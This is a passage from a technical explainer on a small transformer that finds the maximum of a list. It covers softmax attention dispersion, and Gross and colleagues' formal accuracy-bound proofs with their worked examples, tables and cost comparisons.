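A model could get every list in the first and last groups wrong and still be 99.98% accurate. So errors that are entirely predictable from the mechanism can have almost no effect on average accuracy.

These two groups together contain at most 2,653 lists, so they can't account for most of the roughly 45,000 errors made by the model on Gross's slides. Even if that model failed on every list in the first, second and fourth groups, at least 19,000 errors would remain. Most of these are probably in the third group, where a single runner-up is one below the maximum. Thaker's models made the same kind of mistake. All 45,000 errors would amount to less than 5% of the third group, so a close runner-up usually doesn't cause an error. It matters when the slope for the query token or the copying rows of the two tokens are also unfavorable.

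Gibson concludes from such cases that a transformer with 99% accuracy may rely on a property that only 99% of its inputs have. In his example, a network trained on lists of 100 fair coin tosses could safely rely on each list having between 35 and 65 heads, because a more extreme result has a probability of only about 0.17%. For the maximum-finding model, his example of an extreme input is a long list of 62s that ends in a 63. Training on random lists puts almost no pressure on the model to handle this input correctly.

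The accuracy of 0.9992 therefore applies only to lists whose numbers are drawn uniformly at random. The same model could do very badly if all the numbers were between 0 and 5, and someone who knew the mechanism could choose lists on which it fails much more often than one time in a thousand.

### How softmax attention spreads out

A steeper slope would protect the maximum against more copies of the runner-up, but no finite slope protects it against any number of them. Veličković and coauthors, mostly at Google DeepMind, prove a general version of this limit in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024). They call the effect dispersion. Suppose that a head's scaled scores always lie within a range of width *δ*. With *n* items, the weight $a_i$ on any one of them then satisfies

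$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta} \le a_i \le \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta} .$$

An item's attention weight is largest when that item has the highest possible score and all the others have the lowest. This case gives the upper limit, which approaches zero as *n* grows. The theorem extends this to transformers with a finite vocabulary and any fixed number of layers, because their scores are bounded.

Veličković and colleagues then show that dispersion must eventually cause errors in finding a maximum. They consider a list with one large token and *n* − 1 copies of a smaller one. For a large enough *n*, the weight on the large token is too small to register in the computer's number format, so the head's output is the same as for a list of only the smaller token. The two lists have different correct answers, so the network must get at least one wrong.

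The theorem by itself is of very little use for predicting the maximum-finding model's errors. The model's scores span about 63 × 1.236 = 78 points, and *e*⁷⁸ is nearly 10³⁴, so the upper limit doesn't constrain the model on lists of any practical length. The specific condition $e^{bg} > c$ is far more informative, since it shows that five tokens can be enough for an error. The theorem can be more useful for ordinary language models. When Veličković and colleagues gave the small language model Gemma 2B a file of about 4,000 tokens, its heads had an average spread of 5.7. At the end of such a file, a head with that spread can give any single token at most about 7% of its attention.

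The maximum-finding model can still succeed on long random lists despite dispersion. A very long list of random numbers from 0 to 63 contains every number many times, including 63. The weight on each 63 falls toward zero, but their total weight approaches 71% if the slope stays at 1.236. Accuracy falls when the maximum still appears only once and the other numbers become closer to it or more numerous.

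Veličković and colleagues tested such a case. They gave each item a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten classes, and trained a network to output the class of the item with the highest priority. The network had one attention head, with MLPs before and after it, and they trained it on sets of 5 to 16 items. In larger sets, the highest priorities are closer together. Averaged over ten training runs, accuracy was 98.6% for 16 items, 89.7% for 128, 53.8% for 1,024 and 12.4% for 16,384, the last of which is close to the 10% expected from guessing.

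They also tried a remedy called adaptive temperature, which lowers the softmax temperature when attention is too spread out and leaves the trained weights unchanged. The model divides the scores by the temperature before the softmax, so halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the slope. The method raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% for 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% for 16,384. They call it ad hoc and say the theorem still applies to it.

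A temperature of zero would give all the attention to the highest-scoring item and remove dispersion. Veličković and colleagues warn that this can lower accuracy if the wrong item has the highest score. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) retrained their network and found this problem: at zero temperature, it was right on only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items. The network had learned to score some classes slightly higher than others, by the equivalent of 0.002 to 0.006 in priority. Such offsets hardly matter among 16 items, but among 4,096 they are as large as the priority gap between items 8 to 25 places apart. The retrained networks did up to 18.5 points worse than the published ones, so Mohsenvand uses them to explain the failure, not to measure the original method. A different design, which counts how many rivals have a higher priority than each item, stayed at least 99.95%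 accurate up to 16,384 items.

The model for lists of four numbers should make fewer errors at zero temperature, because its tokens are whole numbers with scores about 1.24 apart. As long as the scores are in the right order, the head would give no weight to the runners-up, however many there are. The model would still get lists of very small numbers wrong, because those errors come from the copying table.

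Another approach is to replace softmax with a function that can give a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of such functions called entmax. Adding a token always lowers the other tokens' weights under softmax, but can leave them unchanged under entmax. The simplest member of the family, sparsemax, subtracts a threshold from each score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the weights sum to one. For one 63 with a score of 0 and any number of 62s with scores of −1.236, the threshold is −1, so the 63 gets a weight of 1 and every 62 gets zero. In a comparison on the task of Veličković and colleagues, a version of entmax with a learned temperature performed best on large sets.

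A less drastic change is to multiply the scores by the logarithm of the number of items. In the simplified model with *K* tokens, the maximum's advantage at a gap of one then changes from $e^{1.236}$ to $K^{1.236}$, which is always larger than *K* − 1, the most copies of the smaller number that a list can hold. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) applies a scaled version of this change to language models that search large collections of documents. It identifies dispersion as the cause of their failures as the collection grows.

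## What counts as a proof that the model is accurate

The attention and copying tables explain why the model is usually right and where it is likely to fail, but much of this explanation relies on averages and simplified tables. A guarantee must hold for the exact trained weights, including small irregularities that no one can explain. Gross and colleagues therefore look for an accuracy bound, a number *b* that the model's true accuracy provably can't fall below.

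### The theorem and its proof

Their theorems all have the same form. Write $\mathcal{M}(t)$ for the model's answer to the list *t*, and *l* for the correct answer. Let *D* be a probability distribution over lists and *f* a function that scores answers. The theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\big[f(l,\mathcal{M}(t))\big] \ge b ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over lists drawn from *D*. For the maximum-finding model, *f* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *D* gives each of the 16.8 million lists the same probability. The left side is then the model's accuracy. If *b* is 0.95, the model is right on at least 15.9 million lists.

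The proof has two parts. One is a computation *C* that takes a model's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's average score, whatever the weights are:

$$C(\mathcal{M}') \le \mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\big[f(l,\mathcal{M}'(t))\big] \quad \text{for every model } \mathcal{M}' .$$

Running *C* on a trained model gives *b* for that model. The complete proof is the general argument together with a record of the run, which lets others check each step of the arithmetic.

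Because the argument covers all possible weights, it applies to all 151 models, and the proof doesn't assume that the explanation of the mechanism is right. Researchers use the explanation to choose a computation that should return a high number for models that work as described. If they have misread the model, *C* returns a low number, but the bound is still true. For example, a computation designed around attention to the largest token would return something near zero for a model that attended to the smallest. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge accounts of a network's mechanism, describes *C* as a verifier program with two inputs, the weights and the explanation.

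### Exhaustive checking and the trivial proof

The most direct *C* runs the model on every list and returns the share it gets right. The general argument then takes one line, because the two sides of the inequality are equal by definition. At the other extreme, *C* can ignore the weights and return zero. This bound is valid for every model and takes almost no computation, but it gives no information about how accurate the model is.

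Gross and colleagues compare proofs by their length and tightness. Length is the number of arithmetic operations in the run of *C*. They don't count the written argument because it is much shorter than even a list of the model's weights. Tightness is the accuracy bound divided by the true accuracy, so it is 1 for exhaustive checking and 0 for the trivial proof. For lists of five or more numbers, the true accuracy is estimated, so the tightness is also an estimate, but the bound is not.

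A proof's length is the amount of work needed to check its bound. It excludes the work of finding the bound, including any time researchers spent understanding the model. When a proof uses a singular value decomposition, for example, the length includes the operations needed to confirm that the decomposition is valid and reproduces the original table, but not those used to find it. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a later paper that uses the method, likewise defines a proof's compactness by the operations required to verify the bound.

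The table gives the length of the exhaustive proof for longer lists. Its last column assumes a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers.

| Numbers in the list | Possible lists | Estimated operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2²⁴ | 2⁴⁷ | less than a millisecond |
| 5 | 2³⁰ | 2⁵⁴ | 0.02 seconds |
| 10 | 2⁶⁰ | 2⁸⁶ | 2.5 years |
| 20 | 2¹²⁰ | 2¹⁴⁸ | 10¹⁹ years |

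Gross and colleagues' estimates of the number of operations may be too high. For lists of four, they come to about 8 million operations per list, while following the model's formula step by step takes only tens of thousands. But even a hundredfold error would make little difference for lists of 20.

*C* could also run the model on half of the lists and count the other half as errors. This halves the computation and roughly halves the bound. In their conference slides, Gross and colleagues draw this trade-off as a straight line from the trivial proof to the exhaustive one, and ask whether understanding the model makes a better trade-off possible. Proving an accuracy of 0.95 by partial checking takes about 95% of the exhaustive computation. A proof that deals with many lists at once can prove the same accuracy with about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer than the 2⁴⁷ needed for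 the exhaustive proof.

### Replacing the unexplained parts with their worst values

A shorter proof avoids running the whole model on every list by replacing parts of the model with something simpler. Ablation tests, like the one that set the position corrections to zero, also replace parts of the model. Mean ablation sets the unexplained parts to their average, and resampling sets them to their values on another, randomly chosen input. In their proofs, Gross and colleagues set them to the values that hurt accuracy most, which they call pessimal ablation.

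To see the difference, suppose there are only four possible lists. The explained part of a model gives the right answer leads of 5, 4, 2 and 1 points over its closest rival, and the unexplained part changes these leads by +1, 0, −3 and +1 respectively. The average change is −0.25 and the worst is −3.

| List | Explained lead | Actual lead | Lead with zero | Lead with mean | Lead with worst value |
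|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4.75 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.75 | 1 |
| C | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.75 | −1 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | −2 |
| Share right | | 75% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Resampling gives 87.5% on average, because the model gets lists A and B right with any of the four changes and gets C and D wrong only when the change drawn is −3. All three standard methods overstate the true accuracy of 75%. Worst-case replacement can't overstate it, because a list that keeps a positive lead after the worst change also has one after its actual change. Its bound of 50% is below the true accuracy because it counts list D as an error, although the model gets it right.

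This weaker bound takes less computation to prove, because the proof needs only the explained leads and the number −3, and doesn't have to establish which change belongs to which list. If the exact worst value takes a lot of computation to find, the proof can use any number that is certain to be at least as bad, though this lowers the bound further.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to the standard replacements for similar reasons. The network may never produce a zero, and averages and samples come from a finite set of inputs, so a slightly different value might change the result. They study circuits in image-recognition networks, where a circuit is a subset of the network's parts that supposedly produces a behavior. They use automated verifiers to certify that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's when the rest of the network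 takes any values that a continuous range of inputs can produce. This is also a worst-case replacement, but it covers a finite set of reference images and guarantees only agreement with the full network, which may itself be wrong.

The result also depends on how much freedom the replacement has. If a proof for the maximum-finding model allowed any four attention weights that add up to one, the worst choice would put all the attention on a wrong token, and the bound would be zero. Gross and colleagues rule this out by keeping enough of the link between tokens and weights. They still allow some combinations that no real list can produce when this makes the worst case easier to find. A general theorem shows in advance which few cases can be the worst, so *C* only has to fill in the model's numbers for those cases.

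### Other guarantees about neural networks

Most formal verification of neural networks concerns inputs close to a single given input. A typical result is that no change below a certain size to a particular photograph alters the network's classification of it. The proof covers every such change to that photograph but doesn't apply to other photographs. An accuracy bound applies to the whole set of inputs, though by itself it doesn't guarantee that the model is right on any particular one.

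Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the local approach to language models. They study small networks trained to imitate part of a language model in a more readable form. For the region of inputs spanned by synonyms of the words in one sentence, they prove a limit on how far the imitation can depart from the original at a given layer. In GPT-2, the proved limits become looser in later layers. The largest discrepancies they find by searching for bad inputs also grow, so overestimation by the verifier isn't the only cause. Their verifier can't yet track the synonym region through the entire model, so they construct a separate region at each layer from sampled inputs, and each guarantee covers only one layer and inputs near one sentence.

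Statistical learning theory provides bounds on overall performance, but they usually apply to a training procedure. A PAC-Bayes bound, for example, holds with a stated probability, such as 95%, over the random choice of training data. Gross and colleagues start from the finished weights of one model. Their theorem doesn't depend on how training produced those weights, and it has no probability of failure.

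Testing the model on random lists gives statistical evidence of its accuracy with much less work than a proof. If the model answers 10,000 of them without a mistake, a researcher can be 99% confident that its accuracy is at least 0.9995. This works as well for lists of 20 numbers as for lists of four. Sampling is therefore better for someone who only wants to know how accurate the model is. The proofs are worth the effort if certainty matters, or if their length measures how well researchers understand the model, as Gross and colleagues propose.

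### How rigorous the proofs are

The proofs for the maximum-finding model don't meet the strictest standard of formal verification, in which a computer checks every inference. Gross and colleagues wrote the general arguments as ordinary mathematics, and the paper leaves out the records of the runs, although readers can repeat them with the published code. The appendix gives the full argument for checking only lists with at most three distinct numbers. For the even shorter proofs, the key theorem is that the computed accuracy is never higher than the true accuracy, and the appendix supports it only with a one-sentence sketch that refers to earlier results.

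A mistake in one of these arguments could make a bound invalid. For lists of four, the true accuracy is known, and the average bounds from the shorter proofs all lie well below it. This is only a partial safeguard, because a faulty argument can also give a number below the true accuracy. A computer check of the argument could catch such a fault. Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to translate their own proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and someone could presumably do the same here.

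Gross and colleagues accept any logical system in which the time to check a proof is proportional to its length, such as standard set theory. In some other systems, a short proof can take a long calculation to check, so they would count the steps of the check instead of the proof's length.

A second gap concerns arithmetic. The theorems are about real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, but the model and *C* both run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven. Two additional bounds would close the gap. Let *ε* limit the rounding error in *C*, and let *ε′* limit the difference between the accuracy of the ideal model and that of the model as it runs on a computer. The guarantee for the running model is then

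$$\text{accuracy} \ge b - \varepsilon - \varepsilon' .$$

Gross and colleagues leave both bounds to future work and expect existing methods to supply them. The correction is probably tiny for this model, because rounding can change an answer only when two logits are almost equal, and the correct answer's logit is usually several points above the others. Exhaustive checking avoids the problem if the model later runs with exactly the same arithmetic.

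The gap can be serious for other networks. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of floating-point operations and behave differently as a result. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. They also argue that guarantees for a network as it actually runs take much more computation than guarantees for its idealized version. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network by accident, but a user who doesn't trust a network's developer can't rule out that it was built this way deliberately.

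### Other inputs and other scores

The accuracy and its bound are both averages over uniformly random lists. Lists of only very small numbers are rare, so a proof can count them all as errors and barely lower the bound, but the bound is then worthless to a user who has only such lists.

The proofs contain more information than the single number *b*, because *C* checks the lists in groups (for example, it might group them by maximum and query token). *C* counts a list as correct only if it can establish that the model answers that list correctly. If *S* is the set of lists *C* counts as correct, *b* is the share of all lists that are in *S*. For any other distribution *D′*, the model's accuracy is at least the probability that a list drawn from *D′* is in *S*.

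Suppose *S* contains 99% of the lists with a maximum above 31 and 40% of the rest. Only one in 16 uniformly random lists has a maximum of 31 or less, so the bound for uniform lists is 0.95. If half of a user's lists have a maximum of 31 or less, and lists are uniformly random within each group, the bound falls to 0.70. If an adversary can choose any list, the bound is zero.

Gross and colleagues point out that this reweighting is simple because *C* evaluates the groups before combining them. They also warn that the resulting bound may be poor for a distribution far from uniform. A *C* designed for the uniform distribution may do too little computation on the groups that matter to another user, so a low bound doesn't show that the model performs badly on those groups. A different *C* might give a better bound.

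The theorem also allows scores other than accuracy, such as log-loss, which penalizes a model for giving the right answer a low probability. Log-loss depends on the same differences between logits. The exhaustive proof is easy to extend to log-loss, but some shorter proofs need an extra step. They count every list with a close runner-up as an error, which is enough for accuracy because an error scores zero. Log-loss has no fixed worst value, so these proofs would also have to bound the loss on those lists. Gross and colleagues also expect upper bounds on accuracy to be straightforward, mostly by swapping minima and maxima. An upper bound below 1 would prove that the model makes at least a certain number of mistakes.

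## A proof that checks only lists with three distinct values

The exhaustive proof checks each of the 16.8 million lists separately. A shorter proof has to cover many lists at once, and Gross told Filan that he starts by choosing how long a proof may be. If the number of operations may grow with the cube of the vocabulary size, the proof can check a separate case for each of the 64³ = 262,144 combinations of three tokens. Gross explained that each possible maximum needs its own cases because nothing guarantees that the network treats 62 like 61.

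A list of four or more numbers can contain more than three different values, but Gross and colleagues check only three-value lists, which contain the maximum, the query token and at most one other value. For example, the list [17, 50, 47, 30] has the maximum 50 and the query token 30. If we keep those two in place and fill both other positions with either 17 or 47, we get [17, 50, 17, 30] and [47, 50, 47, 30]. Apart from a complication about position, if the model is right on both of these lists, it must also be right on the original.

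### Why a mixed list lies between two simpler ones

Let *m* be the maximum and *a* one particular wrong answer. Full attention to token *t* changes the logit of *a*, relative to that of *m*, by

$$v_t = \text{EVOU}[t,a]-\text{EVOU}[t,m] .$$

A positive value favors the wrong answer and a negative value favors the right one. The head averages these values using the softmax weights, so its total push toward *a* is

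$$P = \frac{\sum_i e^{s_i}\, v_{t_i}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}} .$$

Now fix every position in the list except two, which hold the tokens *x* and *y*. Let *N* and *D* be what the fixed positions add to the numerator and the denominator, and let $u_x$ and $u_y$ be the exponentials of the two tokens' scaled scores. Without the position corrections, the push for the mixed list and for the two lists that repeat a token is

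$$P_{xy}=\frac{N+u_xv_x+u_yv_y}{D+u_x+u_y},\qquad P_{xx}=\frac{N+2u_xv_x}{D+2u_x},\qquad P_{yy}=\frac{N+2u_yv_y}{D+2u_y} .$$

The numerator of $P_{xy}$ is exactly halfway between the other two numerators, and its denominator is exactly halfway between the other two denominators. It follows that

$$P_{xy}=\frac{(D+2u_x)\,P_{xx}+(D+2u_y)\,P_{yy}}{(D+2u_x)+(D+2u_y)} .$$

This is a weighted average of $P_{xx}$ and $P_{yy}$ with positive weights, so $P_{xy}$ can't be greater than both or smaller than both. Gross and colleagues prove the same result by a longer calculation. They show that replacing *y* with *x* and replacing *x* with *y* change the push in opposite directions, unless both leave it unchanged, a property they call convexity.

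Suppose a list of three tokens ends in its maximum. The maximum has weight 1 and value −20, *x* has weight 0.3 and value +15, and *y* has weight 0.1 and value +20. These weights are exponentials of scores, before the softmax divides them by their sum.

| Other two tokens | Numerator | Denominator | Push toward the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* and *y* | −20 + 4.5 + 2 = −13.5 | 1.4 | −9.6 |
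| *x* and *x* | −20 + 9 = −11 | 1.6 | −6.9 |
| *y* and *y* | −20 + 4 = −16 | 1.2 | −13.3 |

The mixed list must lie between the other two. All three lists have the same query token, so the direct path adds the same amount to each and doesn't change their order. If the total is negative for both lists that repeat a token, it is negative for the mixed list too. This holds for each wrong answer separately, so a model that ranks *m* above every wrong answer on both simpler lists also does so on the mixed list.

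When three or more positions are free, we can repeat the step. If the free positions contain two different tokens, one of the two replacements is at least as harmful as the mixture. We can therefore keep replacing tokens, without ever reducing the push, until a single value fills all the free positions. The worst way to fill them thus always gives a three-value list. A list of four has three free positions only when the query token is the maximum. Otherwise one of the first three numbers has to be the maximum, which leaves at most two free.

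The model can be right on a mixed list but wrong on one of the three-value lists made from it, because repeating a harmful token makes it more harmful. The accuracy the proof guarantees is therefore somewhat lower than the model's actual accuracy.

### The most harmful token

In the example, *x* does more damage than *y*, even though its value is smaller (+15 against +20). The head gives *x* three times as much weight, so each copy of *x* adds 4.5 to the numerator, while each copy of *y* adds only 2. A token is harmful if it favors a wrong answer and gets enough attention to affect the result. In the maximum-finding model, the numbers just below the maximum are therefore usually the most harmful, even if some much smaller number has a worse row in the copying table.

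The example also shows why a proof can't simply assume that all the attention goes to the token with the largest value. As noted earlier, that assumption would reduce the bound to zero. Here it would give a push of +20 and an apparent error, although the model is right on all three lists.

Three-value lists rule this out, because the head can give *y* a lot of attention in such a list only if *y* has a high score or occurs many times. For a given maximum and query token, one could rank the smaller tokens by how harmful they are and test only the worst of them. The cubic proof doesn't need this ranking, because it is feasible to test every smaller token.

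### The order of the list

The small position corrections complicate the argument because they change both how much attention a token receives in a given place and what the head copies from that place.

The argument about mixed lists still holds after the corrections to attention. If one of the two positions draws more attention than the other, the numerator and denominator of $P_{xy}$ become weighted averages of those for the other two lists instead of midpoints. Both averages use the same weights, so $P_{xy}$ still lies between $P_{xx}$ and $P_{yy}$. However, the proof must also cover every order of the tokens in a three-value list. The query token is always last, but in a list of 20 tokens with ten copies of the third value, the other 19 can appear in 92,378 different orders.

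Gross and colleagues prove that only two of these arrangements need checking. Rank the first *K* − 1 positions by how much attention they draw for a given query token. In the worst arrangement, equal tokens occupy neighboring places in this ranking. To see why, suppose that a copy of 47 has a rank between those of two copies of 50. Swapping the 47 with one of the 50s moves it to a position that draws more attention, and swapping it with the other moves it to one that draws less. One swap increases the push and the other decreases it, so the original arrangement wasn't the worst. (If a swap leaves the push unchanged, one can rearrange the tokens without affecting the result.)

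So either the copies of the maximum occupy the positions that receive the most attention, or the copies of the third value do. Either arrangement can be the worse one, because the third value can also count against a particular wrong answer, sometimes more strongly than the maximum does. The proof has to be valid for every possible set of weights, so it computes the result for both arrangements and keeps the worse one.

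The corrections to copying are a greater problem for the argument. With them, *x* might do the most harm in one position and *y* in another, and a mixed list could then be worse than both of the lists that repeat a token. Gross and colleagues avoid this by bounding these corrections separately:

$$\sum_i a_i\big(\text{PVOU}[i,a]-\text{PVOU}[i,m]\big)\;\le\;\max_i\big(\text{PVOU}[i,a]-\text{PVOU}[i,m]\big) .$$

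The right side is the correction the model would have if it put all its attention on the worst position. The same shortcut gives a bound of zero when applied to tokens. Here it loosens the bound only slightly because the position corrections are so small, and Gross and colleagues say they didn't pursue a finer bound for that reason. The combined worst case no longer corresponds to any real list, since it may put most of the head's attention on one position for this correction and on another for everything else.

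### Counting the lists

The computation sorts lists by their maximum *m*, their query token *q* and the number *c* of tokens in the first *K* − 1 positions that are smaller than *m*. For each combination, it tests every possible third value below *m*, using *c* copies of that value and filling the remaining positions with *m*. Let *n* be the number of values that pass. The proof can then count

$$\binom{K-1}{c}\, n^{c}$$

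lists as correct. The binomial coefficient is the number of ways to choose which *c* of the first *K* − 1 positions hold smaller tokens. Each of those positions can hold any of the *n* values that passed, in any combination, because a mixture is never worse than the worst three-value list made from it. If *c* is zero, there is only one list to test, and the proof counts it if it passes.

For example, take lists of four numbers with a maximum of 50 and a query token of 30. At least one of the first three numbers must be 50, so *c* is 0, 1 or 2. Suppose every test succeeds except the one with two copies of 49.

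| Smaller tokens in the first three positions (*c*) | Possible lists | Values that pass (*n*) | Lists counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 3 × 50 = 150 | 50 | 3 × 50 = 150 |
| 2 | 3 × 50² = 7,500 | 49 | 3 × 49² = 7,203 |
| Total | 7,651 | | 7,354 |

The proof adds 7,354 to its total. After doing the same for every maximum and query token, it divides the sum by 64⁴ to get the accuracy bound.

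For lists of four, this procedure has 178,816 cases, about one for every 94 possible lists. Each case also takes few operations to test, because the procedure computes the model's five tables once at the start and stores intermediate results that many cases share. The total is about 2²⁵ operations, or fewer than 200 per case. Even if exhaustive checking takes only tens of thousands of operations per list, well below the published estimate, this proof is roughly ten thousand times shorter.

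The reduction in the number of cases grows quickly with the length of the list. For lists of 20 numbers, 1.6 million cases cover all 1.3 × 10³⁶ lists. The number of operations grows as the cube of the vocabulary size, because each case involves three tokens, and as the square of *K*, because there are up to *K* values of *c* and each test applies the softmax to *K* positions. For lists of ten numbers, doubling the vocabulary from 64 to 128 therefore multiplies the estimate by eight, from 2²⁸ to 2³¹ operations.

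The code has to match this argument exactly, but the version printed in the October 2024 slides from Topos Institute differs in two ways. It records the attention paid to the query token, or zero if the query token is the maximum, when it should record the attention paid to the third value. It also counts every list with *c* = 0 as correct without checking the test result. The first mistake leaves out all the harm from smaller tokens in lists that end in their maximum, so the code could return a number that is too high. The algorithm in the final version of the paper corrects both mistakes.

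### Bounds for lists of 4 to 20 numbers

Gross and colleagues report the following results for the cubic proof in the last version of their paper, from December 2024. Each row gives averages over 151 models, and the accuracies for lists of more than four numbers are estimated from samples.

| Numbers in the list | Vocabulary | Accuracy | Proved bound | Operations, cubic proof | Operations, exhaustive proof |
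|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.9992 | 0.9531 ± 0.0087 | 2²⁵ | 2⁴⁷ |
| 5 | 64 | 0.9990 | 0.941 ± 0.011 | 2²⁶ | 2⁵⁴ |
| 10 | 64 | 0.9988 | 0.914 ± 0.021 | 2²⁸ | 2⁸⁶ |
| 20 | 64 | 0.995 | 0.884 ± 0.040 | 2²⁹ | 2¹⁴⁸ |
| 10 | 128 | 0.9972 | 0.882 ± 0.012 | 2³¹ | 2⁹⁶ |

For lists of four numbers, the average tightness is about 0.95. For lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers with the original vocabulary, the bounds took less than two minutes to compute. The proof for lists of 20 shows that an average model is right on at least 88.4% of them. There are too many of these lists to establish this by running the model on every one.

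This proof uses little of the mechanism described earlier. It relies on the separation of the model into attention, copying and the direct path, and it gives good bounds because the model attends mainly to one token and position hardly matters. It looks up the attention score of every smaller token individually, so it doesn't need larger tokens to have higher scores, and a model with a few scores out of order could still receive a high bound. Gross and colleagues say that their convexity theorems apply more generally to tasks that require a model to retrieve one element from a list. The order of the scores matters in the shorter proofs, which run in quadratic time and can't test every third value separately.

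### Where the missing accuracy is lost

For lists of four numbers, the average bound is 0.046 below the average accuracy, so a model gets about 770,000 more lists right, on average, than the proof guarantees.

One cause is the rule that a value must pass with all *c* copies. In the example with maximum 50 and query token 30, the test failed for two copies of 49 and one 50. Only three lists have this form, one for each position of the 50, but the proof excluded 49 from every list with two smaller tokens, which left 297 lists unproved. The other 294, such as [49, 50, 17, 30], contain just one 49, so the head gives 49 much less attention in total, and the model could be right on all of them.

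The proof also loses accuracy by choosing the worst wrong answer separately for different parts of the model. The model makes an error only if one particular wrong answer gets a higher logit than the maximum. Suppose we measure each wrong answer's logit relative to the maximum's logit. After weighting by attention, the maximum contributes −6 to the answer 49 and the other tokens contribute +5, for a total of −1. For the answer 51, the contributions are −4 and 0, for a total of −4. Both totals are negative, so the model is right. The proof instead adds the worst contribution of the maximum, −4, to the worst contribution of the other tokens, +5, even though they belong to different answers. It gets +1 and counts the list as an error. The proof also chooses the worst wrong answer separately for the direct path.

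Gross and colleagues accept this loss to keep the proof short. Checking all 64 answers for each combination of maximum, query token and third value would take steps proportional to the fourth power of the vocabulary size, 64⁴. The proof instead finds the worst answer for each pair of tokens in advance, which keeps the growth cubic. When *c* is zero there is no third value, so the proof can compare every answer properly within the same cubic limit.

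The way the proof treats position causes further losses, which are probably small. If either of the two extreme arrangements fails, the proof counts none of the arrangements as correct. It also always assumes the worst possible position correction to copying.

A simple calculation suggests that most of the missing accuracy comes from lists in which at least one of the first *K* − 1 numbers is one below the maximum. Suppose the value one below the maximum fails every test and all other values pass. The proof then does not cover any of these lists. The share of all lists that it still covers is almost exactly $(63/64)^{K-1}$ with 64 tokens and $(127/128)^{K-1}$ with 128 tokens.

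| Numbers in the list | Vocabulary | Bound if only the value one below the maximum fails | Average proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.954 | 0.953 |
| 5 | 64 | 0.939 | 0.941 |
| 10 | 64 | 0.868 | 0.914 |
| 20 | 64 | 0.741 | 0.884 |
| 10 | 128 | 0.932 | 0.882 |

The agreement is close for lists of four and five, but it doesn't show that exactly these tests fail in every model. Some models may pass a few of them and fail others with a gap of two. The agreement does fit the earlier worst-case estimate for the seed-123 model, where one token could overturn the right answer at a gap of one but not two.

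For lists of 10 and 20 with the original vocabulary, the proved bounds are higher than this calculation allows. Many tests with a third value one below the maximum must therefore pass, even though the tests for longer lists use more copies of that value. Most random lists of 20 have a single maximum that isn't the query token, and the proof tests these with 18 copies of the third value. In the simplified model, passing such a test at a gap of one requires a slope above ln 18, or about 2.9. The models trained on lists of 20 therefore probably have much steeper slopes than those trained on lists of four. This would make sense, because longer random lists are more likely to contain numbers close to the maximum, so training pushes the model harder to separate those numbers from it.

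With 128 tokens, the proved bound is lower than the calculated value, so values two or more below the maximum must also fail many tests. The model's width is still only 32, which may make twice as many tokens harder to distinguish. When the vocabulary doubles, the estimated accuracy falls only from 0.9988 to 0.9972, while the bound falls from 0.914 to 0.882. Most of the drop in the bound therefore comes from lists that the model gets right but the proof no longer covers.

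## Shorter proofs that use the ordering of attention scores

The cubic proof checks every combination of a maximum, a query token and a third value. A proof whose length grows no faster than the square of the vocabulary size can check only pairs of tokens. For lists of four numbers, this reduces the 178,816 cases to 6,301. Gross and colleagues built 100 proofs of this kind. All of them guarantee a lower accuracy than the cubic proof, and they would guarantee very little if the head didn't give larger tokens higher attention scores.

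### What a quadratic proof has to leave out

Two calculations in the cubic proof involve three tokens at once. The first tests each possible third value for each maximum and query token. The second searches for the worst wrong answer. The direct path depends on the query token and the answer, and the copying table depends on the maximum and the answer, so adding the two for every combination takes 64³ steps.

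A proof that can't check each third value has to assume that the smaller tokens in the list are the most harmful ones possible. The bound stays useful under this assumption because of the ordering of the attention scores. At the average slope, a token four below the maximum gets less than 1% of the maximum's weight, so even the worst row of the copying table adds little.

The proof gives a valid bound whether or not the scores are ordered. For each query token, it uses one pass along the row of the attention table to compute, for every *t*, the highest score among tokens 0 to *t*. In an ordered row, this is always the score of *t* itself. If token 3 scored higher than token 40, the highest score recorded for 40 would be the score of 3. The proof would then have to allow for that much attention to a smaller token, which would lower the bound.

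The proof also simplifies the role of the query token. It uses the query token to select a row of the attention table and a row of the direct path, but ignores what the head copies from that particular token. When the head attends to the query token, the proof treats that token like any other token smaller than the maximum. Each list then contains only two kinds of token, the maximum and everything below it. This makes the argument about order easier, because the worst arrangement normally puts the copies of the maximum in the positions that draw the least attention.

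### The gap table

The gap table stores a whole number *g* for each combination of maximum *m*, query token *q* and number *c* of tokens below the maximum (including the query token if it is smaller than *m*). The proof runs a single test that covers every list in the group whose smaller tokens are all at least *g* below *m*. If the test succeeds, the proof counts all these lists as correct. It counts lists with a smaller token closer to *m* as errors, without examining them. If the test fails, the proof counts no list in the group as correct.

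Suppose a list has a maximum of 50 and a query token of 30. Suppose also that the gap is 2 when the list has one token smaller than the maximum, 3 when it has two, and 4 when it has three, counting the query token.

| Smaller tokens, including the query token | Gap | Values allowed in the other places | Lists counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 to 47 | 3 × 48 = 144 |
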